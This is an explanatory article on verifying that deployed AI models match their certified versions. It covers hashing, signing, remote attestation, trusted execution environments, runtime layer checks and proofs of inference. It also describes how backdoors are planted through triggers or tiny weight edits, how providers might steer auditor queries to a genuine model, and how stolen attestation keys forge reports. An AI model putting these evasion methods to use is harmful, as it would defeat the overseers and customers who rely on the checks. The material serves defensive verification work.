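# Verifying that a deployed AI model is unaltered and behaves as certified

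## What has to be checked in a learned model, and what a code check leaves out

Verifying a deployed AI model means gathering evidence that it is the same model someone earlier tested or approved, and that it behaves as the approval describes. A developer, an outside auditor or a regulator examines a model and records a finding, such as a test score or a list of tasks for which the model is fit. Months later, a company runs a model under the same name on its own machines, and the people who rely on it see only its answers. If anyone has altered the model in the meantime, the finding may no longer hold. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a research meeting, describes the worry that an auditor or user may be dealing with "a modified version for which the evaluation results are no longer valid".

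The standard way to check that ordinary software is unaltered is to compute a short fingerprint of the approved program and compare it with the fingerprint of the installed one. Fingerprinting only the program is not enough for a learned model, because most of the model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers set during training, and these can change while the program that reads them stays the same. The *certified model* is the exact model, including its settings, that passed the tests, and the *deployed model* is whatever model answers users.

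### Code, weights and settings

The program code is the most familiar part of a deployed model, but an inspector can learn the least about the model's behaviour from it. During inference, which means running a trained model to produce an output, the code loads numbers called weights and multiplies and adds them in a fixed order. The same code can run many different models, and the weights make them behave differently. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, describes weights as the "operational logic" of the systems that use them.

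The settings are more varied, and people forget them most easily when they speak of "the model". In a chat service, the best known is the system prompt, the text a language model receives before anything the user writes. According to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), it sets the assistant's identity, tools, output format and rules for refusing. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave the same requests to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering, but the models' ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones changed much less. The result is firmest for the ten open models, because the three commercial ones received only 28 to 30 requests each. A refusal rate on a certificate therefore applies to a model together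 with its system prompt. The effect can be larger on other tasks. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of the cases it should have flagged under a neutral system prompt and 98.5% under a security-minded one, with the user's request worded neutrally both times.

The sampling rule is another setting. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and this rule picks one. The temperature control flattens or sharpens the probabilities, while top-p and top-k exclude the least likely tokens. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes careless combinations of these controls as a defect because they make behaviour harder to reproduce across providers and updates. Many services also have a reasoning-effort control, which sets how long the model works before it answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving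 You?* (2026) tested an audit for swapped models. The audit raised a false alarm 8% of the time after a small change in temperature, and 61% of the time when the effort control was moved between its lowest and highest positions. When the model really was different, it raised an alarm 78% of the time.

Numerical precision is less visible. Quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, so 0.7312 might be rounded to 0.75. Kurtskhalia (2026), in *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias*, observes that quantisation largely determines what it costs to serve an open model, and that people often consider the 4-bit version of a mid-sized model "nearly free" in lost ability. Average scores support that opinion better than individual answers do. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) points out that accuracy can hold steady while the model gets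 different questions right. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports, for example, that 8-bit versions reworded most replies and changed the safety label on 3–10% of prompts while the overall rate held steady.

How alarming that is depends on how much the original model's answers vary from run to run. With random sampling, two runs of the same unrounded weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for one model and 18.9% for another. When one of the two runs used the 4-bit version, disagreement rose only to 18.1% and 19.4%, increases too small to distinguish from chance. For the first model, however, a finer measure showed that quantisation had made individual labels less stable.

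Changing a model's number format can change its outputs even when both formats use the same number of bits. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16, which covers a wider range of sizes, and FP16, which keeps more digits. They ran the same small models on the same prompts and hardware, with randomness switched off so that the program always chose the most likely next token. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts still gave different outputs. This happens because rounding decides which token is chosen when two candidates score almost equally, and every later token then builds on a different text. On one model, 19% of answers to school-level maths problems switched between right and wrong. Operators routinely switch between these formats, sometimes only because a software library has a different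 default.

Hardware also adds variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results for twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests a machine handles together). Across them, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition-maths test, had a standard deviation of up to 9%, or about three of the test's 30 problems. Even so, an auditor who re-runs a prompt and gets a different text can't conclude from that alone that the model was altered.

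In some models, routing means that a small router inside the model sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that quantisation changed 31.0% of the router's first choices in one such model, even though the router's own weights were not quantised, because rounding earlier in the network had altered the router's inputs. Routing can also mean choosing which model, or which copy of a model, handles a request. Preprocessing is whatever happens to an input before the model receives it, such as cropping an image or rescaling a number. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) groups the necessary pre- and post-processing with the model in a single "AI/ML constituent", which is the sensible boundary for working out what the whole will do.

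### Three questions, and the tools for the easiest

The basic tool for comparing any of these parts is the cryptographic hash, a short value that a standard procedure computes from a file. In practice, changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same hash. In a speech-recognition project described in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), the download program rejects a model file whose hash differs from the expected value. The project does not rely on file size, because two files of the same size can have different contents.

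A hash check is only as reliable as the source of the expected value, so a publisher can add a digital signature. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed that exact file. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, builds it into an application or uses it in another training run. The advice assumes that nobody has compromised the training machines, because a model corrupted before signing would still have a valid signature.

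An *identity check*, which can be done with hashes and signatures, determines whether the deployed code, weights and settings are the certified ones. An *execution check* determines whether the stated model computed a particular output from a given input. A *behaviour check* determines whether the model acts as its certificate describes, including on inputs that nobody tested.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups identity and execution together. It distinguishes checking that models and their outputs "were generated as claimed" from checking that models have the required properties. But identity and execution are worth separating, since a company can keep the right weights on its disk and show them to any inspector while answering customers from a cheaper model on another machine. A remote customer is poorly placed to check identity, execution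 or properties. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) analyses a situation in which the customer cannot inspect the weights, the provider's logs or the routing, and can only observe behaviour. An inspector with access to the machine can do more, for instance by using attestation, a signed hardware report of what the machine has loaded.

### A classifier with two weights

A very small model is enough to show how the checks come apart. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, about an application. It computes

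score = 2*a* − *b*

and approves the application if the score is above zero. The code is the instruction to multiply each input by its weight, add the results and compare the sum with zero. The weights are 2 and −1, and they sit in a separate file. For the input (1, 1) the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the classifier approves.

Now someone changes the second weight from −1 to −3. The score for the same input becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier refuses. The code and its hash are unchanged, so an inspector who compares only code hashes finds nothing wrong. The weight file may well be the same size as before, so the inspector would have to hash its contents to detect the change.

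Suppose an engineer restores the weight to −1, but a configuration file now sets the preprocessing step to triple the second number. The applicant still submits (1, 1). The classifier receives (1, 3) and computes 2 − 3 = −1, which is again a refusal, but now the code hash and the weight hash both match the certified values. Both altered systems compute 2*a* − 3*b* from the applicant's numbers, so the applicant gets the same decision from either. An identity check must also cover the settings to detect the second alteration.

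A hash check can also flag changes that don't affect behaviour. Doubling both weights, to 4 and −2, changes the hash of the weight file but leaves every decision the same, because 4*a* − 2*b* is above zero exactly when 2*a* − *b* is. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that any modification of the weights changes their cryptographic hash. Harmless edits therefore fail the check along with harmful ones, and a mismatch doesn't measure how much behaviour has changed.

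Suppose the inspector hashes all three parts and they all match. The service could still return "refused" for (1, 1) without running the classifier, so execution has to be checked separately. Even if the service runs the classifier faithfully every time, the decisions can still be wrong. The certifier tried three inputs, (1, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 2), which scored 1, −1 and 4, and the decisions were all correct. The written policy also requires a refusal whenever *b* is above 8, but the certifier didn't try such a case. When an applicant submits (5, 9), the score is 10 − 9 = 1, and the classifier wrongly approves the application. The deployed model is identical to the certified model, which already had this fault when it passed.

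Such a fault may be an accident or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that the trigger can be an ordinary phrase or a random string of letters. An attacker can also require several triggers at once so that the behaviour does not appear during the developer's own tests.

### Why nobody can simply read the weights

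The classifier has only two weights, so a reviewer could have found the fault by inspecting them. It approves everything on one side of the line *b* = 2*a*, and the policy plainly requires something else. Reviewers of ordinary software also compare code with requirements, but on a larger scale. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers at the strictest level must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, points out that code with no requirement behind it counts as a finding against the applicant even if it works correctly.

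Training makes it hard to trace a model's implementation back to its requirements. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts that a designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe a learned implementation. It gives the example of a network with thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to a higher-level requirement. EASA likewise finds that existing assurance methods do not fit the move "from programming to learning". No weight in a large network stands for "refuse if *b* is above 8" in the way that a line of code might.

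A learned model seems hard to check mainly because there is no readable link between a requirement and the numbers meant to satisfy it. Zietsman attributes the difficulty largely to randomness, because the same input can give different outputs. But the two-weight classifier has no randomness, and the FAA's discussion concerns learned systems that are fixed and deterministic in operation. Ordinary software also has configuration files and untested inputs, and a matching code hash never proved a program correct, but it did identify code that a reviewer had been able to read.

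Without that reading, engineers must rely on tests and analysis. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, calls for evidence that the model will meet its safety requirements throughout operation in every defined operating scenario. Engineers can supply all of that evidence for some small systems. If *a* and *b* each take a thousand possible values, a computer can try all million pairs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) does the same for aviation neural networks by covering an entire input space that the designers have divided into discrete steps. Researchers have also formally verified safety properties of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes such methods as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. Trying every input is also infeasible for a language model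 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which has about 10^45 possible prompts of ten tokens, and real prompts run to thousands of tokens.

Another exception is a network built to match a written rule instead of trained on data. *Spec2Weights* (2026) certifies small networks of this kind that a language model writes from a specification. The certificate states the inputs for which the network is exact. Outside that range, the network fails without signaling an error. A network built from a wrong specification, such as an outdated tax schedule, can still be certified.

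### Who or what changes a model

Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, ahead of insiders. One method they describe is the model swap, in which the attacker trains a corrupted model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with its weights. Hashes and signed checkpoints are a good defence against a swap, but they don't protect against what Banerjee and Aarne consider the main method, planting malicious examples in the training data. That corruption enters the weights before anyone certifies them, so the deployed model matches the certified model exactly.

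Tampering is easier for insiders because employees who work on training already have access to the data and the weights, and Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override the security controls. Suppliers could also tamper with a model, since it may pass through a public repository, a company that adapts it and a hosting firm before it reaches a user. Some customers buy access through a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for relays that replace the model, override its settings, or mix genuine answers with answers from a substitute.

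The provider itself may have a motive to substitute another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists cheaper substitutes that a provider might serve under an expensive model's name, including a smaller model from the same family and a quantised version of the advertised model. The paper also gives innocent reasons for substitution, such as the need to send requests to a less busy variant when demand is high.

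Bugs and undisclosed updates can change a deployed system's behavior even when the provider has no motive to cheat. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding product to a caching bug, a lower default for reasoning effort and changes to the system prompt. It said the inference layer was unaffected. Providers also revise the models themselves, and Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that tracked changes in ChatGPT's abilities over time.

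How useful a check is depends on why the deployed model differs from the certified one. Repeated testing has a fair chance of exposing a bug, since nobody is concealing it. But Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can recognise the questions auditors tend to ask, send those to the genuine model, and serve everyone else a cheaper one.

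## Signing and attesting code, weights and hardware

A hash comparison is easy to defeat when the operator of the machine does the hashing. A provider that has swapped in a cheaper model can run a small program that prints the expected hash, and a remote customer cannot tell this output from a real result. *Remote attestation* instead relies on a chip in the machine that the operator is not supposed to control. The chip records what the machine loads and signs the record with a secret key, and someone elsewhere compares the record with what it should contain.

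### From power-on to a signed report

Every such scheme begins with a root of trust, a component that the checker must accept without proof because nothing beneath it can verify it. In many servers this is a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip. In NVIDIA's Blackwell line of GPUs, the processors on which many large models run, it is a private signing key that is fused into the chip at the factory and, according to NVIDIA, never exposed to software.

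When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before handing over control. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the operating system's kernel, and so on. Engineers call this measured boot, and each hash is a measurement. Measuring a component does not stop it from loading, but it leaves a record that somebody can object to later.

The trace goes into a register that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only *extend* it, by the rule

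new register = hash(old register, new measurement)

Suppose the register starts at 0 and the machine loads firmware, a boot loader and a kernel with measurements F, L and K. The register ends at hash(hash(hash(0, F), L), K), which also depends on the order of the measurements. If an attacker replaces the kernel, the final value changes, and the attacker's kernel can't restore the right one. To do so, it would have to find another measurement that turns the wrong value into the right one, which nobody knows how to do for a sound hash function. The register holds only a single fixed-length value, so the machine also keeps a list of the measurements, which a checker can replay to see whether it produces the same final value. The scheme depends on whatever takes the first measurement, because compromised firmware at that point could record the hash of a good boot loader and then load a bad one.

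A remote checker now asks for the register's value, and sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the machine's reply as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(Code), nonce)

where sk is the secret key in the hardware. The checker uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature covers both the expected code hash and the nonce it has just sent. Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report on Monday, install another model on Tuesday and send Monday's report to everyone who asked.

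*RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines an architecture called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). The machine under examination is the *attester*, and its signed report is *evidence*. A *verifier* appraises the evidence and issues a result, which a *relying party* uses to decide whether to trust the machine. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a system not known to be in a good state. For a deployed model, the attester is the server that runs the model, and the relying party might be a customer about to send a prompt.

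The verifier also needs reference values, the measurements that good software would produce. The IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft format for supplying them, names manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible sources. For AMD's servers, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists an open-source tool that computes the expected launch measurement of a virtual machine. If the operator supplies the reference values, a match shows only that the machine runs what the operator chose. The values for a certified model should therefore come from whoever tested it.

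The last step prevents a machine from reading the weights if its evidence fails. The owner of the weights encrypts them and gives the decryption key to a key server, which then also acts as a relying party. The server releases the key only to machines whose evidence passes.

Most current designs run all this inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that hardware isolates from the rest of it, including from the operator's administrators. On cloud servers the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

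### Getting the weights into the report

A server can pass every step above with the wrong model on it, because the firmware and kernel measurements don't depend on which weights it loads afterwards.

The verifier first needs a trustworthy expected hash for the model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that treats a model as a bundle of files. The publisher lists a hash for each file and signs the whole list. The list can include weights, configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Checking the files against this list would have revealed the altered configuration file in the two-weight classifier. The list would not cover a system prompt that a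 service adds from outside the bundle.

Signing is also better than behavioral testing at catching small malicious edits. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. A hash check would catch that edit, but testers could easily miss it. The article also reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. The verifier still has to check who signed the model. In another experiment, the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into an open model from Alibaba using a public dataset and a rented GPU, and anyone could sign such a model with their own key.

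Legitimate changes, such as quantisation by a hosting firm, also invalidate signatures. A signed provenance record addresses this by stating which program produced the new file and from which input. Maruseac and colleagues' group plans to extend its signed format to cover training data sources, model versions and the hardware used. Such a record can show that a 4-bit file was made from the certified one, though the certificate's test results may not apply to the new file.

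The server has to report the hash of the weights it actually loads, so that it can be compared with the expected one. A program inside the TEE hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the digest into the evidence. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what an Intel TDX report contains: measurements of the virtual machine's image and of Intel's own TDX software, a set of registers for run-time data, and a free field that software can fill, which can hold the digest of the weights. The hardware attests to which program is running, but the digest is reliable only if that program hashes the same weights it loads. A program that hashed the certified file and loaded a different one would also have a stable measurement, so someone has to have read the program's source code to rule this out.

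Large models complicate attestation further because they run on GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models (such as a test score, which a later section covers), treats the GPU as untrusted until the virtual machine has obtained a signed token from it. The token covers the GPU's configuration, such as its boot code, its firmware and whether its confidential mode is on. It doesn't cover the weights in the GPU's memory, so the weight digest has to come from the CPU's side. A verifier needs both the GPU's token and the CPU's report, and some assurance that they come from the same machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* covers an arrangement in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, and the hardware encrypts traffic between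 CPU and GPU and between GPUs.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system by outside researchers, points out that the virtual machine holds all sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. An attacker who gets into the virtual machine can reach the GPU's work without attacking the GPU. Sentry, a system that Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss, partly addresses this weakness by checking models and datasets against signed digests as they enter GPU memory, but it does not attest what happens to them afterwards.

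### What the makers have designed

NVIDIA runs its own verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The service compares the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements with a reference manifest, and the virtual machine can then receive secrets such as the key to the weights. NVIDIA also made the chip and holds the reference values, so a customer who uses the service trusts one company for most of the chain. Confidential mode reduces speed only slightly. On a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, NVIDIA measured 1.0% to 7.5% less output per GPU with the mode on, across loads from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

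NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies the same steps to containers (packaged applications that a data centre can start and stop automatically). It also lists problems the design does not solve. Attestation does not remove bugs from the application inside the TEE or stop an operator from shutting the workload down, and applications must secure their own network connections.

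Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes early research rather than a finished service. Because some AI accelerators do not fully support confidential computing, the design keeps the trusted part very small. A loader program on an isolated virtual machine decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often, and it can only send requests to the loader. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, whose process ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A TPM measures each stage of the boot, and a keyserver checks the measurements before it releases any keys. Techniques for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic relied on its compute providers for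 physical security and for the security of the software that isolates virtual machines.

The sketch is designed to protect the weights from theft and keep users' data private. It is less useful to a customer who wants to know which model answered, at least while Anthropic runs the keyserver, because the customer never sees the check. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the trusted code and run independent keyservers, and those would be more useful to a certifier.

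Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, lets the user's device decide whether to trust a server. Apple publishes its server software for outsiders to inspect and enters the measurement of each release in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in the log. Apple can still change the software whenever it likes, but it has to log the change publicly for phones to accept it, so it can't secretly give one user a different version.

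The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 for developers who hand their weights to customers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how a customer's server gets the key to decrypt the weights. The server first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Its CPU, and where required its GPU, then signs evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running workload and a transport key that will protect the decryption key in transit. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether those certificates have been revoked, and whether the evidence is fresh. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this workload can recover it. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in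 two commercial clouds.

Passing all 91 cases in the public test suite shows that the protocol's logic works as written. It doesn't show that a particular server's hardware produces valid evidence, because the tests use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration doesn't show this either, since it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. A developer has to test the hardware's evidence on the server itself.

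OPAQUE's chief platform officer sums up the purpose as "WCM protects the model from the customer". Conditional key release controls where the certified weights can go, but it does not stop an approved machine from also loading another model that needs no key. To check the model's identity, the customer or auditor needs the digest of the weights in use. TRACE, which OPAQUE (2026) announced in August 2026, comes closer to providing this. It is a common format for signed records of which software ran, under which policies and with which tools, and it builds on RATS and an existing standard for software provenance. According to the announcement, possessing the weights and controlling the servers "does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified".

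### After the check

NVIDIA describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event", so it adds no time to individual requests. This is also a weakness, because the server may keep answering requests for weeks while the report covers only its state at startup.

Suppose the server running the two-weight classifier starts with weights 2 and −1, hashes them and sends an accurate report. An hour later, an attacker exploits a bug in the server software and changes −1 to −3 in memory. The classifier now refuses applicants who submit (1, 1), but the file on disk is unchanged and the report is still genuine. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Requesting another report with a new nonce would not reveal the change, because the machine would sign the same stored measurements again.

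Chantasantitam and colleagues list several ways in which a system can stop matching its attestation report. An attacker may corrupt or replace the weights after they are measured, or redirect the program so that its output no longer comes from the attested model. If a server holds several models, an attacker may also tamper with the routing between them. These attacks all happen inside the TEE, which only protects against interference from outside. They note that widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, have had exploitable flaws that could allow such attacks.

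One remedy is to keep checking the model while it runs. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models on phones and similar devices, to stop a reseller from replacing the manufacturer's model. A phone's trusted execution environment (TEE) normally has only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, far too little for a language model, so the model runs outside it. AttestLLM enlarges the secure area and, at regular intervals, copies in a few randomly chosen layers (the successive blocks of computation that make up the model) to check them.

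The TEE checks each layer using a watermark rather than a hash. Before shipping, the manufacturer adjusts each layer slightly so that a stored test input produces an output that encodes a secret pattern of bits. The TEE feeds the test input to the copied layer, multiplies the output by a secret matrix and looks for the pattern. If any bit is wrong, the device stops the model.

Sampling gives a probability of detection that anyone can work out. Suppose a model has 80 layers, an attacker has altered one, and each round checks 4 at random. The altered layer escapes a round if it is among the 76 that nobody checked, so it escapes with probability 76/80 = 0.95. If each round draws its layers independently, it escapes 100 rounds with probability 0.95^100, which is about 0.006, or 0.6%. In general, with M layers, t of them altered, k checked per round and r rounds, the chance of escape is

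P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Layers in model | Altered | Checked per round | Rounds | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| 80 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 36 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 31% |

The third row is Zhang and colleagues' own example, an attack on 4 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B during a 1,000-token conversation, with a round every 100 tokens. An attacker who needed to alter only one layer would escape detection much more often, as the fourth row shows. In the 80-layer case, detection takes 20 rounds on average, so at the same interval the altered model would have produced about 2,000 tokens before being detected.

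The calculation assumes that the check always detects an altered layer. When Zhang and colleagues retrained four layers of a 32-layer model, all four failed the check, and when they retrained the whole model, every layer failed. They did not test edits designed to leave the watermark intact, but argue that an attacker could not make such edits without the secret matrix and pattern. A hash would detect these edits. The watermark also changes the model slightly, so a certifier would have to test the watermarked version.

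AttestLLM also assumes that the device's operating system can be trusted. It relies on the operating system when monitoring which memory the running model occupies, a check meant to stop an attacker from keeping a clean copy of the model for the TEE to inspect while a different one answers the user. This assumption may be reasonable for a phone in a reseller's hands, but much less so for a cloud provider suspected of serving a cheaper model, since the provider controls the operating system. AttestLLM does have low overhead, adding about 8% to 9% to the time per token, compared with 473% to 626% for running the whole model inside the TEE in segments.

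### Evidence about a single answer

A *proof of execution* ties the evidence to one run, which makes it an execution check in the sense of the previous section. The verifier sends a challenge and names the function to run. The root of trust monitors the run and, only if it finishes without interference, signs a statement covering the challenge, function, input and output. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) implemented this on a small microcontroller that classifies camera images, adding 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to each run.

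Servers are harder, because a server's TEE encloses an entire virtual machine and the hardware has no uniform way to separate the models inside it. EVOLVE, a November 2026 system from Chantasantitam and colleagues, separates them in software. When a developer compiles the application, EVOLVE replaces nearly every instruction that writes to memory with a call to a small monitor. It does the same for jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. The monitor is in the virtual machine's firmware, so the start-up measurement covers it.

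A customer then requests a model and supplies an input. The monitor marks that model as the only one allowed to write to the output area, and keeps four flags. One records that the run began and one that it finished. The other two start at 1 and drop to 0 if any code makes a forbidden write or jump. If a second model on the same server tries to overwrite the answer, the monitor blocks the write and sets a flag to 0. When the run ends, the monitor puts the input, output and flags into the free field of the TDX report, which the hardware authenticates. The customer accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1.

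A mathematical proof shows that the functions making these decisions meet their specifications, but it does not cover the monitor as a whole. Writes to the input, to the monitor and its flags, and to the output by the wrong code are forbidden, but writes to the chosen model's own weights are not. If a bug in that model's code overwrote its weights, all four flags would apparently stay at 1, unless the memory holding the weights happened to be read-only.

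With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The largest of these models was 29 megabytes. The slowdown depends on how much arithmetic a model does between writes, because each monitored write adds about half a microsecond. Some networks with very little arithmetic ran more than three times slower. EVOLVE can't yet be used with commercial language models. It works only on CPUs and cannot detect writes on a GPU, and NVIDIA's drivers need a full operating system kernel, which the current design doesn't support. Cryptographic proofs can tie an output to a model without trusted hardware, but they take much more computing time.

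### Flipped bits and stolen keys

Memory faults can change weights without any bug in the software. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker accesses some memory cells so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring cells the attacker has no permission to write. Flipping a single exponent bit can turn a 16-bit (FP16) weight of 0.5 into 32,768. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory, and the flips cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. Checking a digest of the weights at start-up would not have detected the change, because the bits flip after the check.

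The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs isolated flips. According to *GPUThor* (2026), it was enough to stop four earlier GPU attacks, which produced only tens of flips in each bank of memory. One of the four had used its flips to take control of the whole system. *GPUThor* presents an attack that targets GPUs with error correction switched on, so a certifier should not assume that error correction will always be enough.

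Attacks on the signing keys do more damage to attestation, because they make the report itself worthless. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a home-made device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. The device cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such equipment. With a stolen key, they could sign a report for any machine, protected or not. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection, and they presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own. They also extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes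 and that the researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at the highest trust level.

A second attack from 2025, Battering RAM, also works between the processor and the memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current server TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel's older protection for consumer machines varied the result with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to protect more memory, up to a terabyte instead of 512 megabytes.

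The manufacturers do not plan to fix the vulnerability. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation because AMD considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. Intel takes the same position, and told the researchers that no update to existing processors could change the memory encryption. The designs above are also vulnerable. *PAL\*M* and EVOLVE do not aim to defend against physical attacks, and the Weight Custody Manifest's broker cannot tell a genuine signing key from a stolen one.

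Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that recovered the secret seed for the key the processors use to sign their attestation reports.

The proposed defence against the physical attacks is to verify where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* notes that a server in a closely guarded data centre is harder to tamper with, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to verify the location of their hardware or to accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the same problem. Verifying location helps a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and worries about outsiders, but it does little for a customer who suspects the provider, because the building's guards work for the provider.

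## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an output

A customer who relies on attestation has to trust a chip, and anyone who steals the chip's key can forge its signature. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider sends the answer along with a block of data that nobody could feasibly produce unless the answer follows from one particular set of weights. The customer can check this proof with ordinary software, without trusting a chip. The mathematics is decades old, but researchers have only recently applied it to large language models, and it still takes a lot of computation.

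### From commitment to accepted answer

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the provider's claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

where W stands for the weights, x for the prompt, r for the random seed used in sampling, y for the answer and F for a fixed procedure that computes the answer from the other three. The provider must not choose r, or it could try many seeds and keep whichever answer it preferred.

The provider first publishes a commitment to W, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Many systems use a Merkle tree. The provider cuts the encoded weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Nobody knows a feasible way to find different weights with the same root. The provider can later reveal one block and the hashes needed to compute the root from it, and a customer can confirm that the block belongs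 to the committed weights without having the rest. With a million blocks, that takes about 20 hashes. An ordinary file hash fixes the weights equally well, but checking it requires the whole file. A provider that wants to keep the weights secret also mixes in random values before hashing, so that nobody can test a guess about a block against its hash.

The provider runs the model on the customer's prompt, sends the answer, and builds a proof that the committed weights map that prompt to that answer. The customer gives the commitment, prompt, answer and proof to a verifier program, which accepts or rejects the proof. The customer never receives the weights. If the commitment is the certified model's, an accepted proof satisfies both the identity check on the weights and the execution check on that answer.

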